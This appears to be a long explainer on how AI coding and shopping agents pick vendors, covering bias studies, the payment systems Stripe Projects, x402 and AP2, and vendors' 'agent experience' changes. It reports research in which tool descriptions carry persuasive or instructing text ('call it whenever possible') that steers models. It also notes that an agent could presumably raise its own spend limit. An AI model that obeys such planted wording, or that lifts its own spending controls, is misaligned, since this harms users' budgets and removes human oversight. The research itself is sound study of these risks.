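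Claude Code's tendency to recommend Anthropic's models is hard to interpret alone, because those models may simply suit the job. A newer study, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), used a control group to test whether models favour their own makers. It gave the same 20 programming jobs to ten models whose makers sell suitable cloud services, or are closely tied to a company that does, and to control models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no such tie. If a Google model uses Google's services in 50% of its programs and the control models do so in 30%, its bias is 20 points. Subtracting the control models' rate removes the effect of a service being popular with every model.

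Six of the ten models showed a clear bias towards their own developer's services. The bias was 18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for GPT-5.4 mini. Microsoft's services counted as OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. When the models worked as agents and built a ten-file project, the bias rose to 39.2, 30.8 and 18.2 points respectively. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce it.

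An agent's early choices also carry over to the rest of the project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's share in four later files was 90%, although those files did unrelated jobs such as translation. Staying with one provider is reasonable because it gives the team a single account and a single bill. To separate this convenience from favouritism, Catal and colleagues supplied the first file, using different providers. Three models mostly continued with the provider in that file, but their later files matched it 28 percentage points more often when it was the company that made the model.

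Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest bias, dates from 2025, so GPT-5.4 mini is the better guide to 2026 models. The study did not test Claude or repeat the earlier test of replacing a service in a user's code.

### Position in a list

Blankenstein and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate bias toward a particular API from bias toward a particular position in the list. They collected APIs from a public marketplace and sorted them into ten clusters of five that do the same task, such as weather forecasting or translation. For each cluster, they prepared 100 requests that all five APIs could handle. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list so that a different API came first each time.

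Their first measure, API bias, compares the shares of calls with an even split. If a cluster has K APIs and API number i gets a share P<sub>i</sub> of the calls, the bias is half the sum of the differences from 1/K:

$$\delta_{\text{API}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is the share of calls that would have to go to a different API to make the split even.

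Suppose five equal APIs get 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the calls. An even share is 20%, so the differences are 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points, which add up to 80. Half of that is 40 points, a bias of 0.40. The formula halves the sum because it counts every misplaced call twice, once at the API that got it and once at the API that missed it. (The Gini index of the same five shares is 0.50, so scores on the two measures are not comparable.)

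Positional bias uses the same formula, but P<sub>i</sub> is the share of calls that go to place i in the list, whichever API is there. If the first place gets 40% of the calls and the other four get 15% each, the differences are 20, 5, 5, 5 and 5 points, and the positional bias is 0.20. Model bias is the average of the two biases, or 0.30 in this example.

All seven models that the researchers tested were biased:

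| Model | API bias | Positional bias | Model bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

These scores indicate more bias than their size suggests. A model that always called the same API, regardless of its position in the list, would have an API bias of 0.80 and a positional bias of 0. A model that always called the first API in the list would have an API bias of 0 and a positional bias of 0.80. Both would have a model bias of 0.40, only slightly above the scores of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini.

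Shuffling the list spreads the benefit of a good position evenly, but it does nothing about API bias. That needs a different remedy, such as the one Blankenstein and colleagues propose, which the section on defences covers. Position mattered most in clusters where the model did not clearly favour one API. Five of the seven models tended to favour the same APIs, so a vendor that loses calls from one of them probably loses calls from the others too.

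All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but position still had a large effect in tests from 2026. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini pairs of tools with identical descriptions, and both models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models in August and September 2026. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, each model picked the one listed first in at least 92% of trials.

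The two studies found opposite preferences in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, the model always picked the first of two tools that differed only in name or description. In Wang's exploratory trials, which used pairs with neutral descriptions, it picked the first tool only 21% of the time. The studies used different tasks and prompts, which may be enough to reverse the effect. A vendor therefore can't assume that the top of the list is the best position, even with a tested model.

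Shopping experiments found similar instability. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three 2025 models in a mock online shop called ACES, where an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the basket. The tests covered eight kinds of consumer goods, such as staplers and washing machines. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share about fivefold, from 4.5%. Position effects remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, and when they told the models to ignore position. An earlier preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row, so a model update can move sales from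 one seller to another.

A real difference between the options can remove the effect of position. Li and colleagues gave models two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second person. When the request did not ask for a copy, position mostly decided the choice. When the request did ask for one, all five models picked the capable tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Position seems to matter mainly when the options otherwise tie, which happens more often when a developer describes a need vaguely.

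### The wording of descriptions

The simplest way to test how wording affects a model's choice is to offer it two copies of the same tool and edit the description of one. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, using 258 requests from a standard test of tool use. They ran each request with the tools in both orders to balance out the effect of position, and counted a call only if the model filled in the tool's fields correctly.

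One added sentence described the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and instructed the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy in 78% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was nearly the same. Each part of the sentence also worked alone; with GPT-4.1, the claim of effectiveness gave a ratio of 4.4 to one and the instruction gave 3 to one.

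The effects of other edits depended more on the model. Claiming that the tool is actively maintained gave it a ratio of 4.3 to one with GPT-4.1 but only 1.8 to one with Qwen. Mentioning a famous company or person raised use by 9% to 44% with GPT-4.1 but hardly at all with Qwen. A more professional or more casual tone made little difference with either model. When Faghih and colleagues combined the most effective edits in one description, both models used the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original.

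These models date from 2024 and 2025. Wang tested the idea again on GPT-5.4 nano and mini, using claims that contained no instructions or facts. The added text praised the tool, called it popular, said experts vouched for it and promised delighted users. Together, these four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of picks by 44 points with nano and 43 with mini. Superlatives such as "world-class" worked best. A checkable fact, such as a weather forecast's resolution, helped only about as much as one superlative.

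Wording still sways newer models, though by very different amounts. In Wang's exploratory tests with longer sales texts, DeepSeek-V3 picked the promoted tool in 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. No single kind of praise had a clear effect on Claude.

Technical details can matter even more than the prose. Every tool lists the fields it needs, such as a recipient and a subject for an email. Li and colleagues changed these fields and nothing else. Renaming the recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10% across the five models, probably because "recipient_id" sounds like an account number and the request contained an email address. Renaming it "receiver" left the share between 35% and 51%. When the researchers added the same explanation of the field to both tools, the drop disappeared.

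Blankenstein and colleagues had found that fields matter least, but they scrambled the fields' descriptions, whereas Li and colleagues changed the fields' names and structure. Both studies found that the tool's own name has little consistent effect. Li and colleagues also found that tools tend to get more calls when their descriptions explain their fields, so a vendor can gain calls honestly by documenting a tool clearly.

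The newer results have two limits. Li and colleagues turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, which coding agents normally use. Most of the models in both studies are small or mid-sized. Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger versions of Qwen3, so the effects may be weaker in the large models that developers pay most for, but neither study measured this.

### Wording against price and ratings

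Tests with identical tools exaggerate the effect of wording, because the model has no other basis for choosing. In ACES the products also had prices, ratings, reviews and brands. Allouah and colleagues first had each of three shopping agents choose 200 times from eight products. They then gave a second model the market shares and a picture of the shop, and asked it to rewrite one seller's description to appeal to the agent without inventing any features. Finally, they repeated the 200 trials with the new description.

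The rewritten product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the rest had large effects, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone case with Gemini. A seller can't tell in advance which rewrites will have an effect, but they are cheap enough to try on every product. The experiment changed only one seller's text, so it does not show what happens when all eight sellers rewrite theirs. Since the shares add up to 100%, much of the gain would presumably cancel out.

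Most software products are more like the goods in ACES than like identical tools, because an agent that searches the web finds prices, documentation and reviews. The marketplace APIs in *BiasBusters* fall between the two. Across those 50 APIs, promotional words had no clear link with a model's choices. The best predictor, though a weak one, was how closely the description matched the request. *BiasBusters* measured seven features, including length and age, which together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

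In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of wording in money. They showed models two matched products, added a one-sentence claim to one of them, and raised its price until the model picked it only half the time. Six of the claims and framings they tested looked equally strong at equal prices, with the model choosing the product in at least 95% of trials. But the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. The study is from October 2026 but relies partly on older models such as GPT-4o.

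An agent's choice also depends on who makes a claim about a product. In ACES, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's share from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered the same 10% share to 8% or 9%. The models seem to treat the shop's endorsement as evidence and to discount an advertisement slightly. But they have no way to check a seller's own description, and an attacker can automatically optimise one to attract more calls, as a later section explains.

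### Whether an uneven share is an error

Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring an API for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, but their formula measures how far the selections are from an even split. That matches their definition only if the APIs are equally useful. They checked that the APIs in a cluster do the same task, but those APIs may still differ in speed, reliability or price. In the weather cluster, one API stayed underused even after they made the selection random, perhaps because GPT-4.1 mini had trouble calling it correctly.

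A popular product may also deserve its lead. It usually has better documentation and more published examples, so a model is more likely to write working code for it, as the team that struggled with Maestro's thin documentation found. More people have looked for its security holes. A prior that comes from millions of developers' code partly reflects what worked for them. These experiments didn't measure whether the favoured product led to better or safer software, so they can't show how much of the prior is justified.

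Popularity does not fully explain the models' choices. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices for cloud hosting with a report on market shares. Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in more than 30% of the models' code, while Microsoft had 23% of the market and appeared in 2% of the code. This gap may not reflect bias, since the test asked for small Python programs and many of Microsoft's customers are large companies with other needs. A model's bias towards its own maker is harder to explain by popularity, because the control models were given the same jobs. But Catal and colleagues warn that this bias does not prove intent, or that the chosen service is worse. Google's models may have better information about Google's services and so write better code for them.

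If five products really are equal, a developer loses nothing when the agent always picks the same one. But the other four vendors lose sales, and a security hole or outage in the chosen product affects many more projects at once.

Some choices are errors by any standard, such as silently replacing a service the user had chosen or paying more for the same thing. When Allouah and colleagues made one of eight identical products slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product differed only in having a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials. Both models did better when the differences were larger.

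The most serious error is picking a tool that can't do the job. Wang added praise to tools whose limits were too low for the request, such as a file tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file. GPT-5.4 nano picked such tools in 16% of trials without the praise and 51% with it. The rate for GPT-5.4 mini rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. The mistakes were most common when the model had to convert units or the limit was only a little too low, though Wang tested too few kinds of task to be sure of the cause.

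Developers can prevent some of these errors by saying what they need. In ACES, the newest models almost never erred when the request named a budget, a colour or a brand. A request to a coding agent can likewise state the largest file the app must handle, the monthly budget and the services the company already uses.

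## How an agent opens accounts and pays

An agent that only recommends a product leaves the purchase to a person, who creates an account on the vendor's website, enters a card number and copies the access keys into the project. These steps can change what the agent chooses. For example, Fable 5 wrote its own login because only the user could open a Supabase account. Stripe and AWS now let agents do most of these steps.

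### Stripe Projects, step by step

The payment company Stripe runs Stripe Projects, a command-line program that can open accounts with more than 60 software vendors. A developer might ask a coding agent to set up a web app with Supabase, Vercel and PostHog. The agent then runs the same commands a person would type.

An agent starts with Stripe's catalogue of vendors, plans and prices. If it needs a login service, it can find Auth0, Clerk and WorkOS there, as well as Neon, Privy and Supabase, which sell login alongside other services. But the catalogue also narrows the choice. In late November 2026, it did not include Sentry, which agents picked most often for error tracking in Amplifying's tests. In its guide for agents, Stripe tells them to check the catalogue first and not to tell users to sign up by hand for services in it. An agent that follows this guide will probably favour vendors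 that work with Stripe.

When the agent adds a service, Stripe links the developer's existing account at that vendor or creates a new one. The link lasts until the developer removes it, and later projects can use it. A person still has to sign in to Stripe and add a payment method for paid plans. Stripe suggests doing this before the agent starts, so that browser windows don't interrupt its work.

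Two optional settings remove most of the remaining questions. One confirms actions automatically, and the other accepts a vendor's terms of service without asking. A company that uses the second setting can agree to terms that none of its employees has read.

The next step is provisioning, in which Stripe creates a working instance of the service, such as a test database, in the developer's account with the vendor. Stripe collects the access keys, stores encrypted copies, and writes the keys in plain text to a file called .env that the app reads its settings from. It keeps this file out of version control so the developer doesn't publish the keys with the code, and sets the file's permissions so other users of the computer can't read it.

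But a coding agent usually runs under the developer's user account, so it can normally read the file. Stripe instructs agents never to display the keys, but a model can fail to follow that instruction. The keys also stay in the file after the agent removes a service, until someone deletes them or refreshes the file. Stripe does not copy keys to the servers that run the finished app, so the developer has to arrange that separately.

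A free plan may be enough for a prototype. When the app needs more capacity, the agent can run a command to upgrade. Stripe then creates a Shared Payment Token, which stands in for the developer's card and lets the vendor charge for that upgrade. The vendor may receive the card's last four digits and the billing address, but it never receives the full card number, so thieves who break into its systems can't steal that number. Using a token doesn't mean the app needed the upgrade.

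### Spend limits and responsibility

Developers can set a global limit in Stripe on what vendors charge, but it applies to each vendor separately. With a limit of $100 and three vendors, each vendor can charge $100, for a total of $300. If the agent adds a fourth vendor, the total can reach $400 without anyone changing the limit.

A developer can also set a limit for one vendor, which overrides the global limit for that vendor. With a $20 limit on one of the three vendors, the three can charge up to $220 in total. To keep the total at $100, the developer has to set a limit for each vendor, such as $50, $30 and $20, and adjust these whenever the agent adds another vendor.

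Agents use the same commands as people, including the one that changes the limits, so an agent could presumably raise its own limit unless the developer has blocked that command.

The developer usually pays for an agent's mistakes. Stripe (2026) published its terms in March, when it still labelled the service a preview. They make users responsible for an agent's purchases as if they had made them personally, even if they did not authorise the purchase, or if the agent exceeded its authority or hallucinated. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. The developer has to take any dispute to the vendor, because the vendor is the seller.

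In the same terms, Stripe writes that it does not screen, audit or certify the vendors' services, so a listing in the catalogue is not evidence that a product is secure. An agent could easily treat it as evidence, since the shopping agents in ACES gave a lot of weight to the shop's "Overall Pick" badge.

### Buying through AWS Marketplace

AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, has gradually given agents more power to buy. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced Agent Mode, a chat assistant that compares products and can start a purchase or draft a proposal for the buyer's colleagues. In May 2026, AWS (2026) released the Agreements API, which lets a company's own programs accept offers and manage contracts. AWS has separate permissions for creating a purchase request and for accepting it, so a company can let an agent prepare an order that only a person may accept.

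The November 2026 update goes further. Shao reports that companies can now give agents a budget for certain products and decide which purchases need a person's approval. For example, a company might let agents buy testing tools within a monthly budget but require a manager to approve every purchase of a login service. Administrators can also slow purchases down by requiring a purchase order before anyone subscribes to a product, which AWS (2025) has allowed since December 2025. This keeps a person involved if only people can issue the orders.

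*AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) reports, citing AWS vice president Julia Chen, that a company's agents can buy "select" products through a payment system called x402, explained below. The charges go on the company's existing AWS bill, under the budgets and controls that its finance team already uses. Sellers have to pass the usual Marketplace review and add AWS's x402 software to their products before agents can buy them this way. These requirements give buyers a check on sellers that Stripe does not promise in its terms, but they also limit agents to part of what the Marketplace sells.

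Two AWS executives give different accounts of whether a person approves an agent's purchases. Yanchyshyn told Shao that agents can buy "100% independently" if the company allows it. Chen told Haranas that the checkout in Agent Mode includes "a human confirmation". They may be describing different routes, with a person confirming purchases in Agent Mode and a company's own agents paying through x402 without confirmation. A company that wants a person to see every purchase should check which route its agents use.

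### Automated security reviews

Even if an agent has permission to spend money, the company still has to decide whether to trust the vendor with its data. Chen says that a security review typically takes eight to ten weeks. AWS is working with Drata and Vanta, which help businesses collect and share evidence about their security, so that buyers can review vendors' records inside the Marketplace.

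Drata's head, Adam Markowitz, described the process to Shao. The buyer has a list of requirements, for instance that the vendor encrypts stored data. The agent collects the vendor's documents, which may include a SOC 2 report (an outside auditor's assessment of the vendor's security controls). It then decides whether the vendor meets each requirement and quotes the passage that supports its conclusion, so a human reviewer can check it. Markowitz says this cuts weeks of work to minutes. Drata sells this kind of automation, so a buyer should test that claim on its own vendors.

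The quotations make it hard for an agent to invent evidence without a reviewer noticing, but the agent may still ask the wrong questions. Companies keep large collections of security questions and pick the ones that suit each supplier. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that an automated search of such a collection can return questions that are on the right subject but miss the purpose of the review. For a login vendor, the search might return a question about how the vendor's employees manage their own passwords, when the buyer needs to know how the vendor stores customers' passwords.

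An agent can also accurately quote a vendor's answer that is untrue. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) tested language models as security reviewers, using simulated answers modelled on real assessments in which business partners generally described their own security positively. In one simulated answer, the partner says it has a secure configuration process for all systems, based on a well-known framework. An agent could quote that sentence and mark the requirement as met, but the quotation would prove only that the vendor had made the claim.

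People who review vendors face the same problem. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of how universities buy educational software, describes a standard 300-question form that vendors fill out about themselves. One participant said the security team didn't have enough staff to check every statement by every vendor. An agent has time to read every statement, but it can't inspect a vendor's servers or interview its engineers.

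An outside audit is better evidence than a vendor's own answers, but a SOC 2 report covers particular systems at a particular time, and the vendor may have launched the product after the audit. A careful review therefore has to check the report's date and scope as well as its findings. It also has to consider that the vendor wrote much of what the agent reads, which gives a dishonest vendor a chance to steer the agent, as later sections explain.

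### Paying for a single request with x402

Subscriptions suit hosting and login services, but an agent may also need something small, such as one set of exchange rates. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 for purchases like this. Its name comes from 402, one of the standard status codes that web servers send, like 404 for a missing page.

In the process SiliconANGLE (2026) describes, an agent requests data from a paid service, which replies with code 402 and instructions for buying access. The agent pays from a digital wallet, receives proof of purchase, and repeats its request with the proof attached. The service then sends the data. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

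AWS handles these steps for developers in a service called AgentCore payments. According to AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), the developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or from Stripe's subsidiary Privy and sets a spending limit for each session. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that the developer can also set when the session expires, and that AgentCore checks each payment against the limit before signing it. This check runs outside the model, so a misleading web page can't make the agent exceed the limit, though it can still make the agent waste money within it.

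The signature on an x402 payment proves that the wallet's key approved the transfer, but it doesn't show who controls the wallet or whether the agent's owner wanted the purchase. As EconoTimes points out, x402 also doesn't confirm that the seller delivered the service.

Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) also uses code 402, according to Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?*, a vendor's guide. AgentCore supports both protocols.

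### Recording permission with AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has allowed an agent to buy, so that sellers and payment companies can check this. It does not move money. Google released the first version in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026.

Each permission is a mandate, a digitally signed record that nobody can alter without detection. In AP2, a Checkout Mandate proves to the seller that the agent may place a particular order, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that the user authorised the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signatures depend on whether the user is there to approve the final order.

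Suppose a manager is present and an agent has chosen a login service for $25. The vendor signs the order, and both mandates include a hash of the signed order. The hash is a short code that changes if the order does. A trusted screen that does not run on a language model shows the manager the details. Once the manager approves, the mandates are signed with either the manager's own credential or a key held by the agent's provider. The vendor and payment companies then check the hash. If someone has raised the price to $250 in the meantime, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails.

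When the manager is away, AP2 works in two stages. The manager first approves "open" mandates with limits, such as one month of a login service for no more than $50. These include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The agent later chooses a vendor and uses its private key to sign "closed" mandates for the exact order, which the manager has not seen. The vendor and payment companies check the agent's signature and that the order is within the limits.

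| Method | Who approves or signs | What a valid payment or mandate shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's payment token | The developer saves a card; the developer or agent selects the plan | The vendor may charge for that upgrade | Whether the app needs the upgrade |
| x402 | The wallet signs the payment | The wallet's key approved the transfer | Who controls the wallet, and whether the seller delivered |
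| AP2, user present | The vendor signs the order and the user approves it | The user approved this exact order | Whether a better product was available |
| AP2, user absent | The user approves limits and the agent signs the order | The order is within the user's limits | Whether the user would have chosen it |

### Why a valid signature does not mean a good choice

AP2's checks can show that a user authorised a purchase, but not that the agent chose well. Suppose the manager's limit is $50 and two login services would do the job equally well, one for $20 and one for $49. The agent picks the $49 one because its website is full of superlatives, which swayed several models in Wang's experiments. Every AP2 check still succeeds, because the vendor's signature is genuine, the hash matches and the price is within the limit.

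The same is true if the agent picks a service that can't do the job. A manager who is present might notice a strange product or a high price on the approval screen. But the screen shows only the order, and the manager would also need to know which alternatives the agent rejected and why.

Aviv and colleagues also conclude that AP2 protects the order from manipulation once the parties have signed it, but does not protect the product listings, messages and tool results that led the agent to that order. They identified 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of set-up, and showed on a test system that all eight were possible. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already argued that correct cryptography in the first version of AP2 did not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

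Signed records are still useful, because they prevent some kinds of fraud and help people establish what happened. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which provides, after a purchase, proof of what the user authorised. This proof helps settle disputes but does not prevent bad purchases. It could even weaken the buyer's case, because if a manager complained about the $49 service, the record would show that the purchase was within the limit.

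### What is already in use

Developers can use Stripe Projects now. AWS made AgentCore payments generally available on August 18, 2026, but did not announce agent purchases from AWS Marketplace until its conference that began on November 30. There has been little time to learn how often companies use these services or how often agents buy the wrong thing.

AP2 is further from everyday use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test in 2026, so they built their own. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* notes that work is under way to bring AP2 to FIDO, an industry alliance that writes standards for secure sign-in.

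x402 has processed a very large number of payments, but most of them say little about demand from agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402 payments on Base, a blockchain. They counted 136.7 million payments in the 280 days to June 23, 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, according to EconoTimes. That is an average of about 32 cents each.

They classified 21% of the payments as fictitious and another 64% as transfers between wallets that appeared to be linked. Some of those transfers may have a genuine purpose. But anyone who wants x402 to look popular can create payments very cheaply, because companies called facilitators cover the blockchain's fees, which averaged about a quarter of a cent per payment.

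The researchers could confirm that only $187,861 went to services advertised in a catalogue. This is a minimum, because they could not see sales outside the catalogue. Their upper limit for independent activity was $20.3 million, so the true figure could be from less than 1% to 46% of the total value. Even the independent payments may not come from AI agents, because the blockchain doesn't show whether a person or a program controls a wallet.

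### How much to leave to the agent

Yanchyshyn thinks each company is responsible for deciding how much its agents may buy alone. He has no objection if a company wants a person to approve every purchase. But if it is comfortable with agents buying a category of product independently, he would let them, because he considers speed the most important thing at the moment. AI tools can change within a week, and he argues that buyers can't wait three months for the latest one.

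Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at Vanta, also expects agents to make more small, frequent purchases on their own. For deals worth millions of dollars, he told Shao, "you're always going to have a human in the loop." A company could follow both positions, but neither resolves how to handle a $20,000 contract, which is too large to ignore but too small for the board to discuss. Both men work for companies that stand to gain from faster purchasing, while the buyers in G2's survey were more cautious.

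The case for letting an agent open accounts and pay on its own is strongest for prototypes, because a month of a login service costs little and the team can cancel it if the prototype fails. But if the prototype succeeds, the team may keep the service without comparing it with others. Catal and colleagues found that agents often stay with the provider they used first. A successful app may also hold real customers' accounts, which are harder to move.

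Price is a poor guide to how much sensitive data a product will hold. A free login service can hold every customer's personal details, while an expensive design tool may hold nothing sensitive. If a company requires human approval only for expensive purchases, a person would review the design tool but the agent would choose the login service alone. Stripe's spend limits can't prevent this, because they restrict only how much the agent spends. A safer rule would require a person's approval for any product that stores customer data, even on a free plan.

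## What vendors change when the customer is a program

Software vendors are redesigning more than sign-up and payment for agents. In 2025, the hosting company Netlify coined the term agent experience, or AX, for the general aim. Netlify's *Agent Experience* describes it as how well an agent can find a vendor's API, call it and recover from errors. Microsoft (2026), which tests its own developer products this way, also checks whether the agent picked the product at all. An agent may use a product flawlessly when told to and still never suggest it.

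### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Agents are already a large part of some vendors' audience. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents' visits to Stripe's documentation grew more than tenfold in 2025 and now make up nearly 40% of its traffic. Agents also send 70% of the requests for API resources (records such as customers and payments) made through Stripe's command-line program. In June 2026, Vercel announced that coding agents started more than half of its deployments (new versions of an app going online), up from under 3% six months earlier. Between those dates, the investment firm Notable Capital reported a figure of roughly 30%.

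These are the vendors' own numbers, and both companies sell services for agents, so high figures help their marketing. Banna doesn't explain how Stripe tells an agent from a person. Agents' share of requests may also differ from their share of customers, because an agent may open twenty pages for a job in which a person would open two, and it may redeploy an app after every small fix. Deployments on Vercel happen only after a person or an agent has chosen Vercel, so counting them doesn't show which of the two made the choice.

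Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of them, a figure outsiders can check because the code is public. The true share is probably higher, because some agents leave no sign. Amplifying also attributed 83% of visible agent output on GitHub to Claude Code, though it counted different units for different agents, such as pull requests for Codex.

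### Six changes and the problems they solve

**Plain-text documentation.** Web pages made for people contain menus, scripts and advertising, which take up space in an agent's context. Stripe therefore offers every documentation page as plain text in Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists, which anyone can get by adding ".md" to the page's address. Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026) warns that a vendor who returns 3,000 tokens of documentation when 200 would do pushes other useful text out of the context.

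The accuracy of documentation matters more than its format. ReadMe's *How Stale Documentation Affects Token Usage and Agent Behavior* (2026) describes an agent that copies an outdated example and sends a field called "user_id". The server rejects it as unknown, and the agent tries "userId", then "userID", then "user.id". A person would complain to the vendor, who would then learn of the mistake. In Microsoft's tests, agents also often noticed that two pages contradicted each other but followed the wrong one anyway.

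**Command-line and MCP access.** An agent works mainly with text, so it has trouble with data that appears only in a graphical interface. One of SEP's developers wanted an agent to analyse results from DotTrace, which measures where a program spends its time, but DotTrace had no way to export them as text. A command-line program avoids this problem. An MCP server can also give the agent tools for the vendor's systems. For example, Stripe's server lets an agent search the documentation and work with live account data.

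More tools are not always better. Microsoft notes that if a developer has 20 extensions installed, the program around the model may shorten or drop some tool descriptions before they reach the model. Vendors probably don't need to rebuild their APIs for agents. Microsoft tested three API styles with six models in 1,356 runs and found that the style did not affect whether the agents succeeded.

**Sign-up without a browser.** Banna writes that agents can now connect an app to an API on their own but still struggle to set up accounts and manage access keys. Stripe Projects handles much of that work. It also keeps separate keys for development and for the live app. Agents use the development keys by default, so a mistake should damage a test database rather than customers' data.

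**Precise error messages.** When a command fails, the error message may be the agent's only information about what went wrong. Microsoft says a message like "Error: operation failed" can send an agent in the wrong direction for ten turns. In ReadMe's example, an error message that named the correct field would probably have ended the guessing after one retry.

Agents also use version numbers to spot updates that may cause problems. By convention, a vendor raises the first number when an update can break existing code. Microsoft gave agents the same breaking update under two labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the update in all ten runs when it was labeled 2.0.0, but in only two when it was labeled 1.4.3, where it often left the app broken.

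**Readable prices and limits.** An agent that compares plans needs the price and the limits in text it can find. Units matter too, since Wang's models seemed to make mistakes when they had to convert them. Some vendors may also have to change the limits and prices themselves. In *The two software development stacks*, Treybig, an investor, gives the example of GitHub's cap on creating repositories. Human teams rarely reach it, but an app-building service may want a new repository for every user session. Treybig also argues that vendors must charge agents by usage instead of per seat (a fee for each employee with an account).

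**Official skills.** A model's training may be out of date, and documentation can't correct that if the agent doesn't read it. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a team replacing an old command-line program for starting SharePoint projects. Asked to start a project, an agent typed the old command from memory. When the researchers told it to use the new program, it treated the instruction as imprecise and used the old one again.

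Microsoft advises vendors to publish a skill, an MCP server or an instruction file on the day a product launches, giving agents the exact new command and telling them not to use the old one. Stripe bundles its skills and its MCP server into one plugin that updates itself, so agents don't keep working from old instructions.

The wording of such text can decide whether it has any effect. Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) tested this on a SharePoint upgrade, which agents tried to do by editing a list of package versions by hand. This doesn't work, because the upgrade also changes other files. When the documentation included a tip recommending the right program, the agent used it in one run out of five. When the documentation instead warned that editing the list alone would make the build fail, the agent used the program in all five. Five runs of one task is a small test, but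 a plausible explanation is that the agent had made a plan before it read the page, and the tip gave it no reason to drop the plan. A vendor could write the same kind of warning about a rival's product, and a later section covers such instructions.

### What llms.txt contains

llms.txt is the cheapest of these changes, and researchers have studied it more than the others. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed it in 2024. The file starts with the site's name and a short summary. Lists of links follow, each with a note about the page it leads to. In the example given by specification.website's */llms.txt*, an invented company explains in one sentence that it builds tools for website authors, then links to its installation guide and its API reference.

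Despite its similar name, llms.txt does not allow or forbid anything, unlike robots.txt, which sets out where crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may go on a website. A second version of the proposal, from 2026, lets a website point agents to the file with a link, so they don't have to guess its address.

Most of these files show little thought about what a model needs. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them. Templates produced 68%, and the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. Half had the full structure that Howard proposed. The file is meant to list useful links, but 23% contained none. Another 2.5% advertised a web address for sale. Only 102 contained promotional instructions, such as telling a model to always recommend the company's product.

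### Who reads it

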